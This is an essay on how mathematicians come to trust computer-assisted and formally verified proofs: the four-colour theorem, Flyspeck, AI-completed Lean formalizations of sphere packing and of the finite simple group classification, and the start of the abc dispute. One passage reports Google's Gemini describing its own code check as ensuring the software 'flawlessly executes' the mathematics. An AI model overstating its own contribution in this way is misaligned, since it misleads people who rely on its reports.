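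In 2000, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier set out to prove that part of Robertson and colleagues' code was correct, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). He succeeded, but then had to determine whether the statement he had proved about the code was the right one. The only way to do that was to formalize the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005.

Spelling out 20 million cases for one configuration in basic logical steps would have been impractical, so Gonthier wrote a reducibility checker in Coq's own language and proved once that any configuration it accepts is reducible. For each of the 633 configurations, Coq then only has to run the checker and confirm that it returns "true". He compares this to checking that 2 + 2 = 4. Accepting the proof therefore means trusting Coq's fast evaluator as well as the kernel's logical rules.

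The calculation was easier to formalize than the graph theory, taking a few months of part-time work rather than a few years. Mathematicians ordinarily rely on pictures to see that a closed loop has an inside and an outside, as in Kempe's argument for degree 4. Gonthier could not use pictures, so he described maps by permutations of a finite set and proved a version of the loop property for maps described this way.

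Gonthier found that the theorem he had first proved was not quite good enough, because a sceptic would have had to understand 5,000 lines of definitions to be sure that it was about maps. The final version rests on about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines about the real numbers. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier estimates that Coq checks 99.8% of the text, which leaves only the statement for people to review.

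| Proof | Calculation | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | Reduction of 1,482 configurations | The reduction programs, the machines and a very long hand analysis |
| Robertson and colleagues | Reduction of 633 configurations, and 13,000 lines of case analysis | The programs, the compilers and machines, and a written proof of ordinary length |
| Gonthier | The same 633 configurations, checked in Coq | Coq with its evaluator, the machine, and about 140 lines that state the theorem |

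### A larger calculation in 2026

Mathematicians have not always tried to make the calculation smaller in later proofs. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) uses 2,822 configurations, more than four times as many as Robertson and colleagues used, but all of them are D-reducible, so the proof does not need C-reduction or its safety checks.

Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time*, use 8,202 D-reducible configurations to prove that a triangulation can be reduced in many separate places, in numbers proportional to the size of the graph. This is a stronger result than that of earlier proofs, which guarantee one such place. Each place is either a reducible configuration or a short cycle that also allows the problem to be simplified. A program can therefore simplify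 a graph in many places at once, and the time needed to colour n vertices grows like n log n instead of n².

This proof relies much more heavily on computers. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, so the programs must sort them into groups and handle each group as a whole. The checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Readers can verify the algorithms as ordinary mathematics and then compare the C++ code with the published pseudocode.

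There is no formal proof yet. Inoue and colleagues say that a formal proof would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries, and that the calculation is so large that it needs an efficient language. The second reason is more convincing. Gonthier wrote new programs inside Coq, so he did not need a formal account of the C programs he started from. But this calculation is much larger than his and might run too slowly in Coq.

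They also asked Google's Gemini to check the pseudocode and the code, but warn that this guarantees nothing. In a footnote, they quote Gemini's suggested description of its own contribution as ensuring that the software "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics", but their warning is more reliable.

### Is it still a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko started the main debate in 1979 with *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He held that traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a person can check each step. Nobody can survey the reductions in Appel and Haken's proof, yet mathematicians accept the theorem. Tymoczko concluded that their confidence depends partly on the reliability of computers, which people know from experience, as they do the reliability of telescopes. He argued that if the result counts as a theorem, then the meaning of "proof" has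 changed and some mathematical knowledge is empirical.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the usual way, then begins to announce others whose proofs are too long to write out. His colleagues eventually accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko saw no difference in principle between this and an appeal to a computer, except that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

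Paul Teller's *Computer Proof* (1980) denies the first premise, that surveyability is part of what makes something a proof. On his view, surveying a proof is how people check that it is one, and a computer gives them another way to check without changing the concept of proof. This answers Tymoczko's claim about the word "proof", but it is a weaker reply to his claim about knowledge, because someone who learns from a computer that a proof exists may still have learned it empirically.

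Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), accept that the proof has an empirical element but deny that this is new. Anyone who relies on a calculation, even one done with a pencil, assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out, that whoever or whatever follows them makes no mistake, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. The history of the theorem supports their view. Kempe's proof was short and easy to survey but wrong, and the error Schmidt found in Appel and Haken's proof was in the part checked by hand. Tymoczko could reply that a reader can recheck a short proof but not a thousand reductions, which is a real difference, though it seems to be one of degree.

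Tyler Burge denies that relying on a computer makes mathematical knowledge empirical. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he compares it with relying on memory. Someone near the end of a long proof trusts their memory of the earlier lines without treating "my memory is reliable" as a premise supported by evidence. Burge thinks people are likewise entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells them unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement can extend to a computer's output. In his view, they have to see the screen to learn the result, but their justification for accepting it does not come from seeing it.

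How persuasive this is depends on whether one may trust a computer before knowing anything about its record. Mathematicians did not act as if they could. Shimamoto asked for a second run, the referees used an independent program, and Robertson and colleagues cited agreement between different machines in defense of their result. All of these checks relied on evidence from experience. Burge can call this evidence extra reassurance, but it seems to have been most of the reason to trust a program written a few months earlier and used for one theorem.

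In 1979 one could reasonably wonder whether the written argument and the programs added up to a complete proof. Gonthier's formalization provided a complete formal proof, which Teller's position required. But nobody can survey that proof either, and people still know it is valid because a computer checked it, so Tymoczko's argument applies to Coq too.

The part of the proof that readers must take on trust has become much smaller and better tested. They now rely on a proof assistant instead of programs written for one theorem, and because many people use the assistant for unrelated work, its faults are more likely to be noticed. A person can survey, in Tymoczko's sense, the 140 lines of the statement and, with more effort, the rules of Coq's logic. The new theorem of Inoue and colleagues does not yet have this protection. Its readers are closer to where readers were in 1996, with published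 code that they can run and inspect but no formal proof that the code does what the mathematics requires.

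## What happens when the referees cannot finish?

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. The twelve mathematicians who refereed it gave up after several years, almost sure that it was right but unable to certify it. Hales then set out to check the whole argument with proof assistants, a project that took until 2014.

### An obvious answer that is hard to prove

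According to the Kepler conjecture, no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Grocers reach this density when they stack oranges in a pyramid. If the balls have radius 1, the pyramid's pattern repeats in cubes of side 2√2, with an eighth of a ball at each of the eight corners and half a ball on each of the six faces. Each cube therefore contains four balls' worth of volume, or 16π/3. The cube's own volume is 16√2, so the balls fill π/√18 of it.

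Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Hales (1998), in *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, traces Kepler's interest to letters from Thomas Harriot, whom Walter Raleigh had asked for a way to count the cannonballs in a pile. Carl Friedrich Gauss later proved the conjecture for lattices, packings in which the balls' centres form a regular grid. A few numbers describe a lattice, but a general packing has infinitely many balls, and the position of each can vary. There is also no single best packing, because one can shift the pyramid's layers in infinitely many ways, or remove a thousand balls from the infinite packing, without changing the density.

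The natural proof for discs in two dimensions gives each disc its Voronoi cell, the region closer to its centre than to any other, and shows that no cell is smaller than those in the densest arrangement. This doesn't work for balls in three dimensions, because some cells can be smaller than the pyramid's. For balls of radius 1, the pyramid's cells have a volume of about 5.66, but twelve balls can surround another so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron with a volume of about 5.55. If every cell were like that, the balls would fill 75.5% of space. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together without gaps, so a small cell must have larger ones nearby, but a proof has to show that they are large enough to make up for it.

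In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging over as many as 13 cells, and in the 1960s he suggested using computers. By 1993 the best proven upper limit was 77.31%. That year Wu-Yi Hsiang published a proof of the full conjecture, but it had major gaps, and Hales published counterexamples to some of its claims.

### From infinitely many balls to a list of graphs

Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson divided space by combining Voronoi cells with another kind of partition. This gave each ball a "decomposition star", a region whose shape depends only on the balls nearby. They scored each star by how densely it was packed, adjusting the score so that the Kepler conjecture would follow if no star scored more than 8. Every star scores exactly 8 in the pyramid and in the hexagonal close packing, which stacks the same layers with a different shift.

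If some other star scores 8 or more, its high score tightly restricts the graph that has a vertex for each ball around the centre and an edge between balls that are close together. Hales called graphs that meet these restrictions tame. A computer search produced a list of about 5,000 graphs that included every tame graph.

Each graph leaves the distances between the balls open, so there is still a continuous range of arrangements to exclude. The score depends on these distances in a complicated way, and finding its exact maximum is very hard. Hales therefore replaced each problem with a linear program, which maximizes a quantity subject to conditions that contain no squares, products or other curved functions. The linear program ignores some of the original restrictions, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. If that maximum is below 8, the graph is impossible.

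*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example of how this works. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x², and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. The conditions become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. The last two make x + y at least 6, which contradicts the first, so neither these conditions nor the original ones have a solution.

When one linear program was too crude, Hales split the arrangements into cases and ran a program for each, about 100,000 in all. This excluded all but three of the tame graphs (*The Kepler conjecture*, 1998). Two were the graphs of the optimal packings, for which he proved separately that no star scores more than 8. The third was the pentagonal prism, which Ferguson ruled out with interval arithmetic in *Sphere packings, V*.

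### Interval arithmetic

The linear programs depend on geometric inequalities, such as a limit on how large an angle can be when certain distances lie within given ranges. Each inequality usually has up to six variables, the number of edges in a tetrahedron, and must hold for every combination of their values within a range. Testing individual combinations cannot prove that, and ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds its results.

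Interval arithmetic deals with both problems by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, it replaces π with the range from 3.14 to 3.15. It always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, so the true value cannot fall outside.

Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. We get a lower bound by subtracting the largest value of arctan x from the smallest x, and an upper bound by subtracting the smallest value of arctan x from the largest x.

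| Range of x | Range of arctan x | Resulting range of x − arctan x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.785 to 1.108 | −0.108 to 1.215 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.785 to 0.983 | 0.017 to 0.715 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.982 to 1.108 | 0.392 to 1.018 |

The first attempt is inconclusive because it combines x = 1 with the arctangent of 2, which never occur together. Cutting the range in half makes both lower limits positive, so two short calculations prove the inequality for infinitely many numbers.

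With six variables, halving every range gives 64 boxes, and halving again gives 4,096. Hales and Ferguson needed something more economical, so they also used the function's slope. The function is at least 0.517 at x = 1.5, its slope there is at most 0.693, and its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is never larger than 0.5. No x in the range is more than 0.5 from the midpoint. The function can therefore fall below its midpoint value by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.409, so it is at least 0.108 everywhere, without any cutting. Hales and colleagues work through this example. (They give the second derivative the wrong sign, which is harmless because only its size matters.)

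### Twelve referees and 99%

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, invited Hales to submit the proof and assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. They received about 250 pages in several papers with varying notation, together with three gigabytes of programs and data. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales's code came to more than 50,000 lines and that Ferguson had written another 137,000 for his calculations. By comparison, the 1996 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines.

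As with the four-colour theorem, rerunning the programs was not enough. The referees held a three-year seminar in Budapest, where they reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, ran some computer experiments and checked many specific assertions in detail. Everything they checked was essentially correct. But much of the proof was a long list of inequalities with little structure connecting them, so a reader who had checked some learned little about the rest. Robert Connelly, quoted in American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*, had suggested that checking such a proof might be more like replicating an experiment than reading line by line.

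In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify it and never would, because they had run out of energy. MacPherson thought a clearer manuscript might have helped. He had asked for one, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year rewriting.

The 99% described how confident the referees felt; nobody calculated it. They had put in far more work than the day or two that an ordinary paper gets, so the *Annals* had better evidence for this proof than for most of what it publishes. Unlike the referees of an ordinary paper, they knew how much they had not checked and said so.

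The *Annals* published an abridged version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the detailed proof in 2006. The *Annals* editors had planned to attach a warning to the paper. Hales (2024) reports in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs when the proof came out. Under this policy, the editors might not have the computer part checked line by line, but they would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

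The proof that the referees were 99% certain of had a gap. Part of the argument assumed that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, and the justification was incomplete. Hales, Harrison and colleagues needed about 13 pages to complete it. The theorem itself was correct. People found the gap while writing out the argument in more detail for a proof assistant, before any software had checked that part.

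### The Flyspeck project

Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. He called the project Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". He later wrote that he started it out of frustration, to bypass the referees, though he also expected formal proof to become important. The estimate of 20 work-years turned out to be about right.

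Much of that time went into changing the proof. Hales recalls that the revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages by 2007, when Christian Marchal published a better way to partition space. Hales rebuilt the argument around Marchal's method, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. In the original proof, people had done as much as possible by hand and used computers only for the rest. The new version used computers for many of the laborious hand arguments too.

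The formal statement bounds the number of ball centres in a container, without using volumes. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that a container of radius r, for any r of at least 1, holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ turns this into a bound on density, π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls near the container's edge and approaches zero as the container grows.

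Hales and colleagues divided the proof into four parts:

| Part | Content | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 300 pages of ordinary mathematics | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | A list of 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 programs | HOL Light | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Nearly 1,000, split into more than 23,000 | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours |

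The inequalities took so long to verify because HOL Light does arithmetic by applying rules of logic, and every addition produces a theorem. Alexey Solovyev, who formalized this part, sped it up by proving large addition and multiplication tables in advance. His team ran the calculation on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014. A second run, at Radboud University that October, took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

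The HOL Light proof did not depend on the correctness of the software that solved the linear programs. For example, the conditions x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 cannot all hold. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 5, which contradicts the third. An ordinary program found multipliers such as 1.42, which is the hard part when there are many conditions, and HOL Light only had to multiply and add.

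The official account, published in a journal in 2017, has 22 authors. The main groups were in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Each lemma had a precise formal statement, so people could prove it anywhere and by any method, as long as the proof assistant accepted the result. The groups still had to reconcile three slightly different libraries for handling lists.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was the gap that the referees had missed. The team also found a bug in the original Java program that listed the graphs. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty part, so its output was correct, and checking that output would not have revealed the bug. But the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof. The project did not confirm that the 1998 proof was free of errors, because the team had formalized a different one.

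### What one still has to trust

Flyspeck combined formal proofs from two systems, HOL Light and Isabelle. The team proved in HOL Light that the Kepler conjecture holds if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. They proved in Isabelle that the list is complete, but no available tool could transfer that proof to HOL Light. Part of the Isabelle proof involved translating the problem into a program and running it, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow. The team instead translated the theorem's statement and all its definitions by hand and used the theorem as an assumption in HOL Light.

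Hales and colleagues called this translation their greatest vulnerability to error, and Hales still described it as the project's weakest link in his retrospective. It requires only copying definitions faithfully, with no mathematical reasoning, so a trained user can check it in a way that nobody could check the original programs. But a mistake could leave a graph unexamined without either proof assistant reporting a problem.

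The inequalities had a similar problem, because the team had proved them in many separate sessions. To combine the results, they used a modified version of HOL Light that accepted a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and everything it depended on matched. An auditor would have to inspect that modification, check that nobody had added an axiom, and confirm that the formal statement really is the Kepler conjecture. Mark Adams, a member of the team, advised auditors to assume malicious intent, not just innocent mistakes. He exported the main part of the proof to HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant, which also accepted it.

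Josef Urban, another member, and an anonymous referee also reran all parts of the verification. The referee could therefore have every step of the formal proof checked, which the twelve referees of the original proof could not do.

### Packing balls in 8 and 24 dimensions

Mathematicians also look for the densest packings in higher dimensions, where a ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of its centre. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the E₈ lattice is the best packing in dimension 8, and within days she and four others proved that the Leech lattice is the best in dimension 24. Neither proof lists thousands of local arrangements, and *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) takes up only 17 pages of the *Annals*.

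Both proofs use a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found in 2003. It applies to packings whose centres are at least 1 apart, and it needs a function f that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin. The Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. If the centres form a lattice, then by a standard identity the sum of f over all the centres equals the sum of f̂ over a related lattice, divided by v, the volume of space per ball. The sum of f is at most f(0), because every other term is zero or negative, and the sum of f̂ is at least f̂(0), because none of its terms is negative. So 1/v, the number of balls per unit volume, is at most f(0)/f̂(0). Cohn and Elkies proved the same limit for all packings. Viazovska found a function for which the limit is exactly the density of E₈, π⁴/384 or about 25%.

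Experts quickly accepted Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. She and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing it in Lean in March 2024 to understand it better and to build libraries for later work. With others, they wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan that divides the proof into small steps, and about 20,000 lines of Lean. In February 2026, Gauss, an AI system built by the start-up Math, Inc., completed the remaining proofs in five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) confirm the five days in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, though one of them works for Math, Inc. According to the company's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the team had expected to need another six months.

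According to the company, Gauss formalized the proof for dimension 24 in two more weeks, using only the original paper as input. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, agrees that the team gave no further help, but points out that the result builds on the work for dimension 8. The human team's definitions were therefore already in place.

| | Kepler conjecture | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
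|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 11 years, or 20 work-years | Almost two years, then five days with Gauss | Two weeks |
| Size | About 500,000 lines | About 60,000 lines | About 130,000 additional lines |
| Who did it | 22 authors, in three main groups | People wrote the blueprint and the first 20,000 lines; Gauss wrote the rest | Gauss, building on dimension 8 |

The last size is the difference between two totals that Math, Inc. gives, 70,000 and about 200,000 lines. (AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) attributes over 200,000 lines to dimension 24 alone, but that is apparently the overall total.) The comparison makes Gauss look faster than it would have been on Hales's problem. The Flyspeck team started with a proof that no referee had certified, had to rewrite it and spent much of their effort on enormous calculations. Gauss started with short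 proofs that experts already believed and, for dimension 8, a plan that divided the work into steps.

The team did not entirely welcome the speed. It had been accepting AI-written proofs and revising them to its own standards, and did not expect a company to finish the project in one burst. Avigad quotes Matt Ballard, who calls this "drive-by proving". Gauss repeated the same passages instead of turning them into reusable lemmas, wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long, and separately proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Its first version of the dimension 8 proof was 80,000 lines long, and Hariharan and colleagues report that cutting it to 60,000 was harder than generating it. Lean accepts the proof either way, but in April 2026 they were still working out how closely it followed the argument they had planned.

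## Who can vouch for a proof spread over thousands of pages?

About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in pieces over some thirty years. Unlike Hales's proof, it never existed as a single manuscript, and no referee had the job of checking the whole. The mathematicians declared it complete in the early 1980s, but one case remained open until 2004. In October 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that AI agents had formalized the entire proof in Lean.

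### Groups that do not come apart

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined and each one can be undone. For example, there are 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Doing one of these turns after another has the same result as a single turn among the 24, and each turn can be undone by one of the 24.

Many groups can be broken down into smaller ones. The 24 turns of a cube, for example, form a group, and each turn shuffles the three axes that join opposite faces. Only four turns leave every axis in place: doing nothing, and a half-turn about each axis. If we count turns that shuffle the axes in the same way as one, the 24 turns reduce to the six ways of shuffling three things. The group of 24 therefore splits into a group of 4 and a group of 6. The group of 4 splits again into two groups of 2, and the group of 6 splits into a group of 3 and a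 group of 2.

A smaller group that one can ignore in this way, like the four turns here, is called a normal subgroup. A simple group has more than one element and no normal subgroups except itself and the group that contains only "do nothing". A finite group always breaks into the same simple pieces, however one takes it apart, much as a whole number always has the same prime factors. But different groups can have the same pieces. For example, the six rotations of a hexagon and the six shuffles form different groups, but both split into pieces of size 2 and 3.

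The 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron do not come apart at all. According to *Digital Finite Group Theory* (2026), they form the smallest simple group in which the order of two transformations can matter. The classification says that every finite simple group belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | What the groups are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic groups of prime order | Rotations by multiples of 1/p of a full turn, for a prime p | The 5 rotations of a pentagon |
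| Alternating groups | Rearrangements of five or more objects by an even number of swaps | 60 rearrangements of 5 objects |
| Groups of Lie type | Sixteen infinite families, mostly built from matrices over finite number systems | The 168 invertible 3 × 3 matrices over the number system with two elements |
| Sporadic groups | 26 groups that fit no family | The Mathieu group M₁₁, with 7,920 elements |

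Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the nineteenth century. The other 21 turned up between 1965 and 1974, a period that Solomon (1995) called a gold rush in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that there are no more groups to find.

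### A proof in five hundred articles

In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group from its involutions, which are transformations that undo themselves, like a half-turn. This meant studying an involution's centralizer, the set of transformations that give the same result whether done before or after the involution. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group except the cyclic groups of odd prime order has an involution.

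The classification starts by supposing that some simple group is missing from the list and taking the smallest such group. The simple pieces of its centralizers are smaller, so they are already on the list. The proof then shows, for each possible centralizer, that the group was on the list too. Different people took different cases, but the cases depend on one another. If someone leaves a case unfinished, an unknown group could exist there and be a piece of larger groups in cases that others consider closed.

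In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher dated the proof's completion to the summer of 1980, when Ronald Solomon filled in the last piece. At least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print. *An enormous theorem* (2007), an unsigned blog post, estimates the total length at over 10,000 pages, while Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) estimates it at roughly 15,000. Both count about 500 articles.

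The unfinished case concerned quasithin groups. Roughly, these resemble groups of small matrices over number systems whose number of elements is a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on). Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript about them but never completed or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years completing the case. Their two volumes came out in 2004 and run to 1,221 pages, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese press report. Solomon had predicted in print that the work would probably appear in 2001 or 2002, and the mathematician Serge Lang telephoned to scold him, saying that nobody can promise a proof before it exists.

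Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that, to his knowledge, the last gap had been closed, but *FormaTheoria* mentions another omitted case, which Koichiro Harada and Solomon repaired later. None of these repairs added a group to the list, which is some evidence that the list was right even while the proof was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about the proof, because nobody had searched systematically for gaps.

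### The second attempt and the people who understand it

Daniel Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began a second-generation proof in 1981, as the first neared completion. They wanted a single series of books that gave full details and relied on a short, explicit list of background results. Texas State University's *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Solomon, reports that eight of the twelve planned volumes had been published and a ninth submitted.

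The project has taken longer than the original proof, and the people who can finish it are getting old. Gorenstein died in 1992. Aschbacher turned 82 in 2026. Solomon was an emeritus professor when he wrote a progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, in 2018. A young mathematician has little reason to spend years learning the proof of a theorem that everyone already accepts. It is therefore hard to meet Hardwig's condition that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Each part of the proof had at least one expert, but many of these experts have retired or died, and what they knew about how the parts fit together was not always in print.

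### Using the theorem in the meantime

Mathematicians were looking for uses of the classification before the gaps in its proof were closed. Aschbacher (1979) listed old problems that it would help to solve once complete. One was a conjecture of Frobenius: if n divides the number of elements in a group, and exactly n of those elements have no effect when repeated n times, then those n elements form a group of their own. The conjecture has since been proved using the classification.

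Proofs that use the classification of finite simple groups often go through its list case by case. For example, *Finite groups that are the product of every pair of non-conjugate maximal subgroups are soluble* (2026) rules out the alternating groups with one theorem, the families of Lie type with several more, and the sporadic groups with a finite check. If a simple group were missing from the list, such a proof would not cover that group, and its conclusion might be false.

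Some authors therefore mark the results that depend on the classification. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) writes "Conditional on CFSG", using the standard abbreviation for the classification, before stating that the number of elements almost always identifies a finite simple group. One exception is a pair of different groups that both have 20,160 elements. Readers can use the label to find what to recheck if the classification fails, though it does not make the result more certain. Other authors cite the classification like any other theorem, so a search for the label would miss many of the papers that rely on it.

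### Axiom's 43 million lines

By August 2026, after about seven months of work, *FormaTheoria*, from a team at Tsinghua University and Warwick, had formalized major parts of the classification in more than 994,000 lines of Lean. On 26 October, Axiom released what it called the first complete computer-checked proof. The company reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and that the result is about 43.1 million lines long.

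Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that the agents followed the first-generation proof. The second-generation proof is better organized but was unfinished. Axiom's initial plan drew on 139 papers and books and had 108 milestones. The website now lists 715 milestones, which suggests how much the older articles had left unstated.

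If the original is 15,000 pages long, the formal version has about 2,900 lines for each page. The combinatorics textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues formalized took about 260 lines per page. Someone who read one line of Axiom's proof per second, day and night, would need 16 months to finish. The 24 days and the number of agents are Axiom's own figures, and the company has a commercial interest in them. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes it as a $1.6 billion start-up. But the code is public, and anyone with a large enough computer can have Lean check it.

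Most of the problems the agents found in the literature were misprints, errors in tables or missing assumptions. Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which deals with an obstruction that can arise in the centralizers of involutions. 虎嗅网 reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem was false and that the group PSL₂(49), which has only 58,800 elements, is a counterexample. Lyons and Solomon worked with Axiom on the repair, which uses a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work.

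So a false step had been in the published proof for forty years, including the 22 years after Aschbacher and Smith's repair. It is not surprising that readers missed it, since later papers needed only the result, and using a true result does not reveal a mistake in its proof.

### Does the proof vouch for the statement?

Lean's kernel can check all 43 million lines, but somebody still has to confirm that they prove the classification. Even writing down the statement is hard, because it includes a definition of every family and every sporadic group. Hales (2018) recalls in *On the statement of the classification of finite simple groups* that when the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked online which objects people would like to see defined in Lean, the most popular answer was the statement of this theorem.

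Buzzard discussed Axiom's version in a November 2026 post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean from more than 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines are essential because they define the objects in the theorem. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

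The definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write and review all the mathematics. People decide what it should cover and instruct the AI reviewers to look for statements that do not mean what they should. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti* concedes that definitions formalized by AI are "a priori, untrustworthy". The organizers hope that trust will grow as more theorems build on the definitions, much as De Millo and colleagues thought it did in ordinary mathematics.

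Buzzard adds that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof tests the list of groups because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on it. If a mistake in the definition of the Monster made that entry describe some other group, the real Monster, which is a finite simple group, would be missing from the list and the formal statement would be false. If the kernel is sound, it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

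Checking the proof cannot show that a definition is too broad. If "group of Lie type" accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. The theorem would also cover too few groups if the formal definition of "simple" were too narrow, but people have reviewed Mathlib's definition.

Counting gives further reassurance about the sporadic groups. Suppose the families are defined correctly and each of the 26 sporadic entries describes exactly one group. The 26 real sporadic groups are all different and belong to no family, so if the theorem is true, each must fill a different entry. Some names could be swapped, but nothing else could be wrong with the entries. On these assumptions, the proof tests the definitions that Buzzard singled out better than it tests any others. An auditor with limited time should probably start with the sixteen families of Lie type, where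 a definition that is too broad would do the most damage.

Höhn's atlas could provide a separate check if someone proved that its groups match the entries in Tau Ceti. By September 2026, the atlas contained Lean constructions of 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, with proofs of their size and simplicity that do not assume the classification. The other eleven, including the Monster, are not in it yet. As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison or a human audit of the 5,600 lines.

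## What happens when experts cannot agree whether a proof exists?

Hardly anyone doubted the classification of finite simple groups, even while its proof had gaps, but mathematicians disagree about whether Shinichi Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture. He posted his proof in 2012, and a journal has since refereed and published it. A small group of mathematicians around him at Kyoto University considers it correct, but most other number theorists don't accept it. The dispute centres on a single step.

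### The abc conjecture

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such a sum is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime counted once. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so the radical is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

Usually c is smaller than the radical, but here it is much larger. The quality of a sum compares the two. It is the power to which one must raise the radical to get c, which equals log c divided by the log of the radical.

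| Sum | Radical | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 15 + 28 = 43 | 9,030 | 0.41 |
| 3 + 125 = 128 | 30 | 1.43 |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 6 | 1.23 |
| 1 + 80 = 81 | 30 | 1.29 |
| 1 + 728 = 729 | 546 | 1.05 |

The last three rows follow the pattern 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ. The middle number is always divisible by 8, but the radical includes the factor 2 only once, so it is never more than three quarters of c. Infinitely many sums therefore have a quality above 1. The conjecture, as stated in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, says that for every ε > 0 only finitely many such sums have c > d^(1+ε), where d is the radical, or equivalently a quality above 1 + ε.

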